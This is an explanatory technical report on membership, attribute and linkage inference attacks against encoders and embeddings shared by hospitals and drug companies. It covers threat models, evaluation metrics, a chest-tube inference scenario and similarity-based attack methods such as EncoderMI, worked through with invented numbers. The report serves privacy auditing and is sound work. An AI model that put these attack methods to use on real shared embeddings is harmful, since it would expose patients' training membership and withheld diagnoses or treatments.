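# Membership and attribute inference attacks on representation-learning models shared across organisations

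## What organisations share and what can leak

Membership inference and attribute inference are privacy attacks on machine-learning models. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record, person or group was in a model's training data. In attribute inference, an attacker works out a withheld fact about a person, such as a past treatment, from the numbers a model produces for that person's record. Both attacks matter to hospitals, banks and drug companies that share models or model outputs instead of raw records.

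The models in this report are encoders, which are trained models that turn an input (an image, a text, a heart trace, a customer record) into a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. The custodian is the organisation that holds the raw data and shares an encoder or embeddings. The recipient is the organisation that receives the encoder, its embeddings or the right to query it.

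### Encoders and embeddings

Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose, to keep things small, that an encoder turns a chest X-ray into three:

| X-ray | What it shows | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Healthy lungs | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) |
| B | Healthy lungs, another patient | (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) |
| C | Collapsed lung, chest tube in place | (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) |
| D | Collapsed lung, no tube | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) |

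The straight-line distance between A and B is about 0.14, and between A and C about 1.24. Similar X-rays have embeddings that are close together, so a recipient who wants to detect collapsed lungs needs only a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one label from embeddings. Here a cut-off on the second number would be enough, and the recipient never needs to see an X-ray. But the third number separates C from D because it records chest tubes, although nobody designed it to and the recipient does not need it for this task. Developers choose how many numbers an embedding contains and how to train the encoder, but they mostly do not choose what each number represents.

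Many encoders learn from data without labels, and two training objectives dominate. In contrastive learning, the developer makes two altered copies of each training input, then trains the encoder to place those two copies close together and copies of different inputs apart. For heart traces the alteration might be a small change in amplitude or a slight shift in time, as Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*. With $B$ inputs in a batch, and so $2B$ copies, training minimises

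$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{2B}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_{p(i)})/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of copy $i$, $p(i)$ is its partner, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the partner's share of a copy's total similarity to everything else in the batch. If the exponentials come to 8 for the partner and 1 for each of two strangers, the share is 0.8 and that copy contributes $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to the average; a share near 1 contributes almost nothing. The encoder gets this practice only on its own training inputs, so copies of those inputs can end up unusually close together, and an attacker can look for that closeness.

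In masked reconstruction, the developer hides part of each input and trains the model to fill it in. The encoder processes the visible part, a decoder predicts the hidden part, and training minimises the average squared error over the hidden positions. To support accurate predictions, the encoder has to capture how the parts of an input depend on one another, such as how one stretch of a heartbeat constrains the next. Some encoders predict the embedding of the hidden region instead of the region itself. An attacker looks for unusually low prediction error on an input, as a sign that it was in the training data.

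### Four forms of exchange

Public cases of sharing come mostly from medicine and drug discovery, and examples from banking are hard to find.

A custodian can share the encoder's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroVFM, an encoder trained on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes from 566,915 studies at Michigan Medicine. It learned by predicting the embeddings of the hidden part of each scan, about 85% of the whole. The raw scans remain restricted, but the weights are licensed for non-commercial reuse. The team writes that sharing the weights spreads what the model learned "without the risk of PHI leakage" (PHI is protected health information under US law). This is a strong claim about two decades of patients, and membership inference can test it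 directly.

An organisation can also keep its encoder's weights private and answer queries. Kiraly and Traverse (2024), in *Taking medical imaging embeddings 3D*, announced a Google research service that takes a user's CT scan and returns 1,408 numbers. Users therefore send raw scans to the encoder's owner. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026), a study that used the service on head and neck cancer, lists the use of a cloud for medical images as a drawback. According to Thelin and Kirmizibayrak (2024), in *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models*, many users of Google's earlier hosted encoders asked to download the models because their datasets could not leave the institution. Google then released the weights of its X-ray, skin and pathology encoders. The same encoder can thus move from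 answering queries to having its weights shared, which changes what an attacker can observe.

A custodian can also run the encoder and share only the resulting embeddings, as a file. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, using more than 370,000 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each X-ray became an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so the whole collection takes up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Each embedding includes the identifier of its source image, so researchers can link it to other information in the hospital database. Only credentialed users who sign a data use agreement can open the files.

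In the remaining form, several organisations train one encoder together. They usually do this by federated learning, in which each partner trains a copy on its own data, sends the updated weights to a server, and receives back a combined version for the next round. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Foundation Model for Generalist Ultrasound Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports training an ultrasound encoder by masked reconstruction across 16 institutions in nine countries, with 1,015,754 images. Some of the images seem to have come from public datasets, so the project may be weaker evidence about private hospital archives than those totals suggest. Drug companies have trained jointly on a larger scale. In the MELLODDY project, described in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, ten of them trained a combined model on more than 2.6 billion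 confidential measurements of over 21 million compounds. A partner who could tell whether a rival had tested a given compound would be carrying out membership inference, even though the secrets concern molecules rather than patients.

### Why organisations prefer this to exchanging records

Organisations share embeddings instead of images partly for reasons unrelated to privacy. The Boston embeddings exist because images are bulky and take a lot of computing to process; Sellergren and colleagues point out that a recipient can train a classifier on the embeddings without specialised hardware. In the head and neck cancer study, moving from images to embeddings cut the number of parameters to train from 97 million to 2,600. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) say that embeddings also reduce storage, transmission and each recipient's computing in research that spans several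 medical centres.

Organisations also withhold raw records because of what they would reveal. Few head scans are public because they show faces. Chemical structures are intellectual property, and *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* notes that even the similarity between two companies' structures is sensitive. Sharing a model instead seems to avoid both problems. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) expresses the common view that weights are "presumably less sensitive" than raw data, though not free of privacy concerns.

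The savings in storage and computing are easy to verify, but the gain in privacy is an assumption, and custodians disagree on how far to trust it. Jiang and colleagues state that uploading only model parameters eliminates the risk of privacy breaches, whereas the Boston embeddings are available only under the same kind of agreement that hospitals use for patient data. The second approach seems safer, because weights are computed from the training records and an embedding from a single record, so keeping the originals in-house does not determine how much a recipient can infer about them. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) warned against assuming that an embedding is safe because it looks like a list of numbers.

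### Membership inference and attribute inference

*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as using an exact input and access to a trained model to infer whether that input was in the training data. A record or person in the training data is a member, and any other is a non-member. The attacker normally starts with the target's record, or something close to it. For example, an insurer might have an applicant's heart trace but not know whether the applicant's data was used to train the model.

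Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If every patient in the set had a certain disease, anyone who identifies a member has very probably learned that person's diagnosis. Wang and colleagues add that membership may reveal that someone attended a particular institution or enrolled in a study. The harm depends on who was eligible. Membership in NeuroVFM's training set would show that a person had a head or neck scan at one large health system, which is far less revealing than membership in the training set of an encoder that an HIV clinic trained on its own patients' data.

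In attribute inference, the attacker has an embedding but usually not the record behind it. The attacker gathers embeddings for which the sensitive attribute is already known, trains a probe on them, and applies it to everyone else's. This need not take much data. Song and Raghunathan focus on attackers with 10 to 50 labelled examples for each value of the attribute.

He and colleagues describe a medical case similar to the toy example above. A custodian releases chest X-ray embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A participating hospital knows from its own records which of its patients had chest tubes. It trains a probe on its patients' embeddings, then uses it to infer which of the other hospitals' patients had a tube. The release did not authorise the hospital to learn about this past invasive treatment. Part of the probe's success may be imputation, since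 anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess at a tube without the embedding. A fair test has to separate imputation from conditional leakage, which is what the embedding adds.

Membership inference therefore threatens the people whose data trained the encoder, while attribute inference threatens the people whose data someone later feeds into it, who may never have been in the training data. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* describes an Italian hospital that predicts length of stay with embeddings from a model trained on American patient records. If the hospital passed those embeddings on, its patients could suffer attribute inference, while membership inference against the model would concern only the Americans. The Boston release is similar, because its encoder learned from 821,544 X-rays from India and the United States before anyone applied it to the Boston collection.

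A defence for one group may not protect the other. For instance, differential privacy during training limits what an encoder reveals about its training patients, but it does not protect a patient whose X-ray the encoder processes later. Similarly, removing chest-tube information from a file of embeddings does not protect the people whose records were used to train the encoder. When a hospital trains an encoder on its archive and then exports embeddings of the same archive, its patients belong to both groups and need both kinds of protection.

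Hu and colleagues use "attribute inference" to mean inferring hidden attributes of training records, whereas Song and Raghunathan use it, as here, to mean inferring attributes of the person behind an embedding. A custodian who reads that an encoder "resists attribute inference" should find out which kind the developers tested.

In a linkage attack, the attacker establishes that two embeddings or records come from the same person, without necessarily learning whether that person was in the training data or anything else about them. Embedding inversion recovers the input itself, and Song and Raghunathan used it to recover roughly 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence.

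### Measuring an attack

To measure an attack, an evaluator runs it on cases whose true status the evaluator already knows. The attack gives each case a score, higher where the evidence for membership (or for the sensitive attribute) is stronger. The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

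$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr[s_+ > s_-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s_+ = s_-]$$

Here $s_+$ is the score of a positive case and $s_-$ is the score of a negative case. An AUROC of 0.5 means random guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for comparing attacks because it requires no threshold and does not depend on how common positives are.

In practice, an attacker needs a score threshold to decide which people to classify as positive. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Attacker advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Evaluators often report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, commonly 1%. Wang and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of people and measure the rates on another, because tuning it on the test cases would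 overstate the attack's performance.

Suppose a threshold flags 60 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members. The true-positive rate is 6%, the false-positive rate is 1% and the advantage is 5 percentage points. Of the 70 people flagged, about 86% are members, but that share depends on the test containing equal numbers of members and non-members. With 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, the same rates would flag 60 members and 990 non-members, so fewer than 6% of those flagged would be members. The 1% is also based on only ten people, and another sample of 1,000 non-members could easily produce five or fifteen false positives.

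AUROC averages over all members, so it can be close to chance even when a few people are almost fully exposed. If ten of 1,000 members score above every non-member and the other 990 are indistinguishable from non-members, the AUROC is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet an attacker who sets the threshold high enough can identify all ten without a false positive. A different attack that raises every member's score very slightly could also have an AUROC of 0.505 but identify nobody with any confidence.

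The true-positive rate can show that a few records are exposed if the false-positive rate is low enough. Suppose an attack identifies ten exposed records among 1,000 members and guesses on the rest. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches those ten plus about ten more by luck, which gives a true-positive rate of 2% and an advantage of one percentage point over guessing. At 0.1%, it catches about 11 members, eleven times as many as guessing would. The lower false-positive rate shows the exposure more clearly, but measuring it takes many more than 1,000 non-members, because 1,000 would allow only one false positive.

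The same problem affects attribute inference. He and colleagues note that an overall AUROC of 0.5 can hide successful discrimination within subgroups. The few people exposed are also unlikely to be a random sample. Song and Raghunathan found that membership leaked especially for infrequent training inputs, which in a hospital would suggest greater risk for patients with rare conditions or unusual scans.

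## Stating what the attacker can see and already knows

The measured privacy risk of the same kind of model can vary widely with what the evaluator assumes the attacker can see and do. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked an image classifier in tests where guessing would be right half the time. An attacker who saw only the model's outputs was right 54.5% of the time, and one who also had the weights was right 74.3% of the time. When several parties trained the classifier jointly, the server that combined their updates was right 79.2% of the time, or 87.3% if it interfered with training by isolating one party. A custodian who tested only against an attacker limited to outputs and then shared the weights would underestimate the risk.

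A threat model is a written statement of who the attacker is, whose data is at stake, what the attacker can observe, what the attacker already holds, whether the attacker can interfere or only watch, and what counts as success. The evaluator should write it before testing, because it is easy afterwards to pick assumptions that suit the result.

*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) defines its threat model as a game, which is a good way to find gaps in the model. In a version applied to people, a challenger trains an encoder on data from a set of people and flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks one of those people; on tails, someone else from the same population. The attacker receives embeddings of that person's data and guesses how the coin landed. To write this game for a real exchange, a custodian has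 to decide where the people outside the training set come from and whether the attacker's data includes the actual training records. The coin flip also makes half of all candidates members, which is convenient for measurement but rarely true in deployment.

### Four attackers

A curious recipient has the same access as an honest one and uses it for something the custodian did not authorise. This may break a data use agreement, but no technical barrier prevents it.

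A partner in joint training sees the shared model after every round and knows which of its own records went in. *EncoderMI* (Liu and Qu, 2021) raises this case for hospitals that train an image encoder together, where one hospital may be able to infer which patients' records another used. A partner can also cheat by altering the updates it sends. The central server is in an even stronger position because it usually receives each partner's updates separately.

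A paying user of a query service chooses inputs and receives embeddings or scores, while the operator keeps the weights and can log every request.

An outsider may obtain embeddings without permission. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists a proxy's responses, downstream storage, logs and the traces that model-serving software keeps as possible sources. Contractual limits do not help, because the outsider has signed no agreement. Still, *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary data breach is often a simpler way to get sensitive information than attacking a model. The outsider therefore matters most where an organisation protects its embeddings less carefully than its records.

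### What each assumption adds

**Black-box or white-box access.** An attacker who has the weights can compute a record's gradient, which measures how much and in which direction each weight would have to change to fit that record better. Training pushes the gradient towards zero for the training records, so a small gradient is evidence of membership. Nasr and colleagues found that gradients helped a great deal, but that the outputs of the model's internal layers added nothing over black-box access. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites other work in which white-box attacks did only slightly better than black-box ones. All these results concern classifiers. *LeakBoost* (2026) considers white-box access realistic for insiders, third-party auditors and people with debugging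 interfaces. If the custodian shares the weights, every recipient has white-box access.

Some services return embeddings, while others return only a score, such as a reconstruction error used to check signal quality. Wang and colleagues compared attacks using each output on heart-trace encoders. For one contrastive encoder trained on heart-failure patients, an attacker with only scores had an AUROC of 0.600 and identified no members at a 1% false-positive rate, while an attacker with embeddings separated members from non-members perfectly. The second attacker also had a reference set of known members, so the embeddings alone may not explain the difference. The non-members came from other datasets, so the attacks may partly be detecting differences in recording equipment. Scores can also reveal more than embeddings. For a masked-reconstruction encoder trained on a different cohort, the AUROC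 was 0.944 with reconstruction error and 0.750 with embeddings.

**Knowledge of the encoder.** Liu and Qu divided an attacker's knowledge of the encoder into the distribution of its training data, its architecture and its training algorithm, and tested all eight combinations of knowing and not knowing. On a set of small natural images, their attack was 88.7% accurate when the attacker knew none of the three and 96.5% when the attacker knew all of them. Knowing only the algorithm gave 94.1%, only the distribution 93.0% and only the architecture 89.1%. Keeping these details secret therefore would not have protected that encoder. However, it had trained for 1,600 passes over just 10,000 images and was probably much easier to attack than a large medical encoder. For attribute inference and linkage, it is more useful to know which encoder produced the embeddings, because an attacker who can run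 the same encoder can turn new scans into comparable embeddings.

**Number of queries.** Liu and Qu make ten altered copies of an image and compare the embeddings of all 45 pairs, so ten queries per image are enough. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) rates up to 100 queries per target as low, 101 to 500 as moderate and anything above that as high. Wang and colleagues used up to 2,000 ten-second windows per person, well above the threshold for high. But a day-long heart recording yields about 17,000 overlapping windows at their spacing, so a monitoring company could send that many in ordinary use. Query limits don't restrict an attacker who has the weights, because nobody else can count or log queries run on the attacker's own computer.

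An attacker needs **auxiliary data from the same distribution** as the training data mainly to train shadow models, which imitate the target encoder. A hospital with similar patients and scanners may well have such data, while an outsider usually has to use public datasets. The quantity seems to matter less than one might expect, since Liu and Qu's attack performed about equally well with 5,000 to 25,000 images. Abascal and colleagues avoid shadow models by checking how similar the embeddings of one person's samples are to each other, although one variant of their attack also uses embeddings from many other people.

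**Some known members.** With labelled members and non-members, an attacker can train a classifier to tell them apart or choose a threshold that works on the target itself. *Embedding Attacks Project* (Pu and Takhirov, 2024), an unfinished report from TikTok, justifies assuming that an attacker has these labels by citing the threat from insiders in organisations with lax data management. A joint-training partner has them automatically. Having the labels does not guarantee success, and the report's embedding-only attacks on five classifiers had AUROCs of just 0.53 to 0.61. When the attacker also had each record's task label, the AUROC for one image classifier rose from 0.55 to 0.69. A custodian who plans to release task labels alongside embeddings should include them in the test.

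To train a probe, the attacker needs attribute labels for some people, but not their names. Some attributes are harder to label than others. Pu and Takhirov suggest collecting face photographs from the internet and labelling them by hand, and a radiologist could also label chest tubes by hand. HIV status does not show in a photograph, so an attacker would need medical records.

Abascal and colleagues call an attacker "strong" if it holds the target's training samples and "weak" if it holds only new samples from the same person. Both succeeded, the strong one more often. It is usually more realistic to assume that the attacker has only new samples. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient scanned at two clinics, where an attacker with one clinic's scans tries to link them to embeddings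 released by the other. That attack works on people whose data the encoder never trained on.

The attacker may also hold other facts about the target. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) varied these facts when testing a model that generates health records. Given only demographics, the model predicted mental-health diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.604, and no patient passed the threshold for a positive prediction. Given the first 50 codes in each patient's record, the AUROC was 0.724 and 202 cases passed, about 72% of them correctly. Part of that increase comes from ordinary medical reasoning. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. A test that gives the attacker a detailed record should therefore also measure imputation from that record.

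### Which exchange allows which attack

The form of exchange mostly settles access, queries and knowledge of the encoder. The remaining assumptions depend on who the recipient is.

| | Shared weights | Query service | File of embeddings | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box | Black-box | Fixed outputs only | White-box, after every round |
| Embeddings or scores | Embeddings; reconstruction scores if the decoder is included | Whichever the operator returns | Embeddings | Embeddings, plus model updates |
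| Knowledge of the encoder | Architecture; training details if published | What the operator publishes | Complete if the encoder is public and named | Architecture and training algorithm |
| Queries | Unlimited and unlogged | Priced, limited and logged | None, unless the encoder is also available | Unlimited and unlogged |
| Similar auxiliary data | If the recipient holds similar records | If the user holds similar records | The file itself, plus any similar records | The partner's own records |
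| Known members | Rare | Rare | Rare, unless the file covers training patients | The partner's own contributions |
| Attribute labels | From the recipient's own records | From the user's own records | From the recipient's own patients in the file | From the partner's own records |
| Target's record | Attacker must supply it | Attacker must supply it | Unnecessary for attribute inference | Attacker must supply it |
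| Membership inference | Yes | Yes | Weak without the encoder | Yes, with the most information |
| Attribute inference | Only with the target's embedding from elsewhere | Only with the target's embedding from elsewhere | Yes | Only if partners also exchange embeddings |
| Linkage | Only with embeddings from elsewhere | Only with embeddings from elsewhere | Yes, most easily with the encoder | Only if partners also exchange embeddings |

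A "yes" means the attacker has the materials the attack needs, but the attack may still fail. An attacker may also have the access described in more than one column. If an organisation publishes an encoder's weights and later releases a file of embeddings, everyone who receives the file has both, even if a different department approved each release.

Linkage can also reveal that a person is in the file. If the file contains only patients from an addiction clinic, revealing this is as damaging as revealing membership in a training set, even if the encoder was trained on entirely different people. A custodian who tests only for membership in the training data would miss this risk.

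### Assuming an attacker who is too strong

Much of the research on membership inference assumes advantages that few real attackers would have. Jebreel and Sánchez examine the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, which compares a model's confidence on a record with the confidence of shadow models trained with and without it. They object that earlier evaluations set the decision threshold using the target model's own labelled data, assumed that half of all candidates were members and supplied nearly perfect auxiliary data. Their "strong yet realistic" attacker can train 256 shadow models on data from the target's distribution, but must set thresholds using those models and assume that at most 10% of candidates are members. Under these conditions, the share of flagged records that were members often fell substantially from its earlier near-perfect level.

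Precision, the share of flagged people who are members, falls as members become rarer. With $p$ as the assumed proportion of members, Jebreel and colleagues calculate it as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The attack from the previous section, with rates of 6% and 1%, has a precision of only 40% if one candidate in ten is a member. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision with one member in ten. To reach that, the true-positive rate must be 171 times the false-positive rate, for instance 17.1% against 0.1%.

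They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, partly because they count an inference as a disclosure only if it is nearly certain. That seems too strict for some harms. An insurer whose suspicion about an applicant rises from 10% to 40% might act on it, and the remaining doubt would do little to help the applicant.

Their condition on cost is more persuasive. They cite Recital 26 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, under which an assessment should consider the means reasonably likely to be used, including cost, time and available technology. They class any attack that needs two or more extra models as expensive. Imitating an encoder trained on millions of hospital scans would require an archive and a computing budget that few recipients have.

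A test that gives the attacker more knowledge or access than a real one would have can still be useful if the attack fails, since weaker versions of the same attack are then unlikely to succeed. If the attack succeeds, the evaluator needs to find out which assumption was responsible. One example to follow is *ImpMIA* (2025), which keeps the target model fixed and removes the usual assumptions one at a time, then all together. Those assumptions are that the attacker knows the architecture and training settings, has candidates from the training distribution, and knows what proportion of them are members.

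### Leaving out the partner with its own records

The opposite mistake is to assume that every attacker is as limited as an outsider. Jebreel and Sánchez forbid thresholds based on the target's training data because an attacker with that data would already know who the members are. This rule is reasonable for an outsider querying a public service, but a hospital in a joint project knows that its own contributed patients are members and can use them to calibrate an attack on other hospitals' patients.

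If the hospital contributed 2,000 patients and held back 500, it has 2,500 labelled cases for the real encoder and may not need a shadow model. Some of the 500 may be mislabelled because another partner contributed them, and a threshold that works on one hospital's scanners may produce more false alarms on another's. Both problems weaken the attack, but the threat model should still include the partner.

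A partner may also face a much higher proportion of members. If a consortium on a rare disease has trained on 60% of a country's patients with that disease, then 60% is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that any new patient with the diagnosis is a member. The same attack that had 40% precision above would have 90% precision here.

Attribute-inference tests can similarly exclude a partner as a possible attacker. He and colleagues note that auditors commonly give the attacker only the embeddings, which understates what a recipient can do if the release includes task labels. An audit that gives the attacker no attribute labels would not cover attacks by any participating hospital that has clinical records.

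### A chest X-ray release

In the chest X-ray case from the previous section, a participating site knows which of its own patients had chest tubes. The custodian used a public encoder and, before release, applied an eraser, a transformation meant to remove chest-tube information.

| Information | Custodian | Honest recipient | Participating site | Outsider with a leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
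| Original X-rays | All | None | Its own patients' | None |
| Released embeddings | All | All | All | All |
| Pneumothorax labels | All | Those released for training | Those released, plus its own patients' | Any that leaked with the file |
| Chest-tube status | All | None | Its own patients' | None for people in the file |
| Public encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once identified |
| Eraser | Yes | No | No | No |
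| Names behind the embeddings | Yes | No | Its own patients' | No |

In this threat model, the participating site has every released embedding, the released pneumothorax labels and the chest-tube status of its own patients. It does not have the eraser but does not need it, because it can train a probe directly on its own patients' erased embeddings. The site tries to infer chest-tube status for all other patients, and succeeds if it does better than chance among patients with the same diagnosis.

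The last condition excludes imputation, from which an attacker can learn a lot here. He and colleagues tested this scenario on 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, of which 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube and 1,253 show both. Someone who knows only that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax can therefore put the chance of a tube at 39%, compared with about 1% for the other X-rays.

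In each round of testing, He and colleagues held out a fifth of the patients as targets and gave the attacker a fifth of the rest, or roughly 3,000 X-rays, perhaps 230 of them with a tube. Because every X-ray came from one hospital, the attacker's patients resembled the targets more closely than a real participating site's probably would. A custodian with data from several sites could make the test more realistic by training the attacker on one site and testing it on the others.

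With the release alone, this attacker cannot use membership inference to expose these patients, because the encoder's developers trained it on other data. The attacker learns that a particular embedding belongs to someone who had a chest tube, but not who that person is. The attacker, a participating site, might identify the person through linkage. If a patient from the release later has an X-ray there, the site can run the public encoder on the new image and look for the closest released embedding. The eraser may make that match harder, so the custodian should test linkage on the erased file as well.

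## Testing whether a record was used to train the encoder

A custodian who wants to share an encoder, or to answer queries with it, needs to know whether a recipient could tell which records it was trained on. The best-known membership attacks do not carry over directly, because researchers designed them for classifiers. A classifier that detects pneumothorax returns a probability for each diagnosis, and an attacker who knows the true diagnosis can check the probability assigned to it. An encoder returns a few hundred numbers, with no true answer to compare them to. The attacker has to find some other quantity that training changes only for the records in the training set.

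### Overfitting and membership

The usual explanation of why membership attacks work dates from 2018, when Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, linked them to overfitting. A model overfits when its average error is lower on its training records than on new ones. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's error on record $x$, on a scale from 0 to $B$, and suppose the attacker declares $x$ a member with probability $1-\ell(x)/B$. The true-positive rate is then one minus the members' average error divided by $B$, and the false-positive rate is the same expression for non-members, so

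$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\overline{\ell}_{\text{non-members}}-\overline{\ell}_{\text{members}}}{B}$$

If the average error is 0.10 for members and 0.25 for non-members on a scale from 0 to 1, even this crude attack has an advantage of 15 percentage points. But a small gap does not prove that nobody is exposed, because the formula averages over everyone, and Yeom and colleagues showed that a model can leak membership without overfitting.

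Encoders overfit too, but a recipient usually cannot compute the training error, because the contrastive loss depends on the other inputs in the batch and on extra layers that developers add for training and normally discard afterwards. Liu and Qu therefore built a classifier on top of an encoder and ran three existing attacks on the classifier. Their accuracy was between 47.3% and 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and Qu also trained an attack on the embeddings, treating them as if they were probabilities, and its accuracy was 49.5% to 50.7%. They concluded that one cannot tell from an embedding alone whether the encoder has overfitted to the input.

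That conclusion now looks too strong. In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also fed raw embeddings to a small neural network, and were right 75.5% of the time against one encoder. The source of the attack's training examples probably explains part of the difference. Liu and Qu's attacker learned from a shadow encoder, and the positions in its embeddings don't correspond to those in the target's. Sun and Zhang's attacker learned from the target encoder itself, using 2,000 known members. (The encoders also differed, and raw embeddings failed against an older design.) A partner in joint training could do the same with its own records. An attacker who relies on shadow models needs a quantity that is comparable across encoders, such as similarity.

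### Similarity between altered copies

EncoderMI, Liu and Qu's attack from 2021, exploits the closeness that contrastive learning produces between altered copies of a training input. The attacker makes $n$ altered copies $x^1,\dots,x^n$ by random cropping, recolouring and so on, gets an embedding of each from the encoder $h$, and computes

$$M(x,h)=\{\,S(h(x^i),h(x^j)) : 1\le i<j\le n\,\}$$

where $S$ is cosine similarity, which tends to be higher for members. The simplest version of the attack averages the similarities and calls the image a member if the average reaches a threshold. Another version sorts them and gives the whole list to a small neural network.

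The following numbers are invented. Suppose an attacker makes three altered copies of a chest X-ray, and their embeddings are (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.4). The cosine similarity of the first two is their dot product, 0.780, divided by the product of their lengths, 0.787, or about 0.99. The other two pairs both come to about 0.96, so the average is 0.97. Whether that is high depends on the encoder, so the attacker computes the same average for ten X-rays whose status is known:

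| Known status | Average similarity of each X-ray |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.88 |
| Non-members | 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.85, 0.82 |

Liu and Qu choose the threshold that makes the fewest errors. Three thresholds, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.935, tie with two errors each. At 0.88 the attack finds all five members and wrongly flags two non-members; at 0.91 it finds four and flags one; at 0.935 it finds three and flags none. Accuracy is 80% at all three, but an attacker who needs to be sure that a flagged record is a member would choose 0.935. The AUROC is 0.88, because the member has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs of a member and a non-member. The new X-ray scores 0.97, so it counts as a member at any of the three thresholds.

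Liu and Qu tested the attack on an encoder they trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. When the attacker had full knowledge of how the encoder was built, the neural-network version was 91.4% accurate and the plain average was 86.6% accurate. The plain average is therefore sensible to try first, since it doesn't require training an attack classifier.

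Liu and Qu also attacked CLIP, OpenAI's public encoder for images and text, with an accuracy of 66% to 75%. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so Liu and Qu joined pairs of photographs to make images that were sure not to be in the training set. The result is weak evidence that the attack detects membership, because random crops of a joined image would look less alike than crops of a single photograph, whatever CLIP had trained on.

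### Neighbouring words and parts of images

Song and Raghunathan had used similarity a year earlier, on text. A word-embedding model is a look-up table with one embedding for each word in its vocabulary. It would be pointless to ask whether a single word was in the training data, since every word in the table was. They asked instead about a window of neighbouring words. Models such as Word2Vec learn by raising the dot product between a central word's embedding and those of the words around it, relative to randomly chosen words. The score for a window with central word $w_0$ and neighbours $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is therefore the average similarity

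$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v_{w_0},v_{w_i})$$

where $v_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. "Blood" and "pressure" would be close together whichever hospital's notes the model had learned from. But if a rare drug and a rare diagnosis occur together in only one patient's notes, their closeness is evidence that those notes were in the training data. This would explain why infrequent inputs leaked more in Song and Raghunathan's experiments.

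Sentence encoders often learn to pick out the true next sentence from a set of random ones. An attacker therefore tests whether a pair of sentences was in the training data, and the natural score is the dot product of their embeddings. Song and Raghunathan reported a 30% improvement over random guessing for both words and sentences, and considered membership inference a lesser threat than their other attacks. Their attacker also needed some examples with known membership.

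Developers have also applied embeddings to places visited and videos watched, so a window could cover part of somebody's week instead of part of a sentence. Hiding the embedding table may not help much. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) found in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* that the leakage persisted in text classifiers and text generators built on word embeddings, even when the attacker could not see the embeddings.

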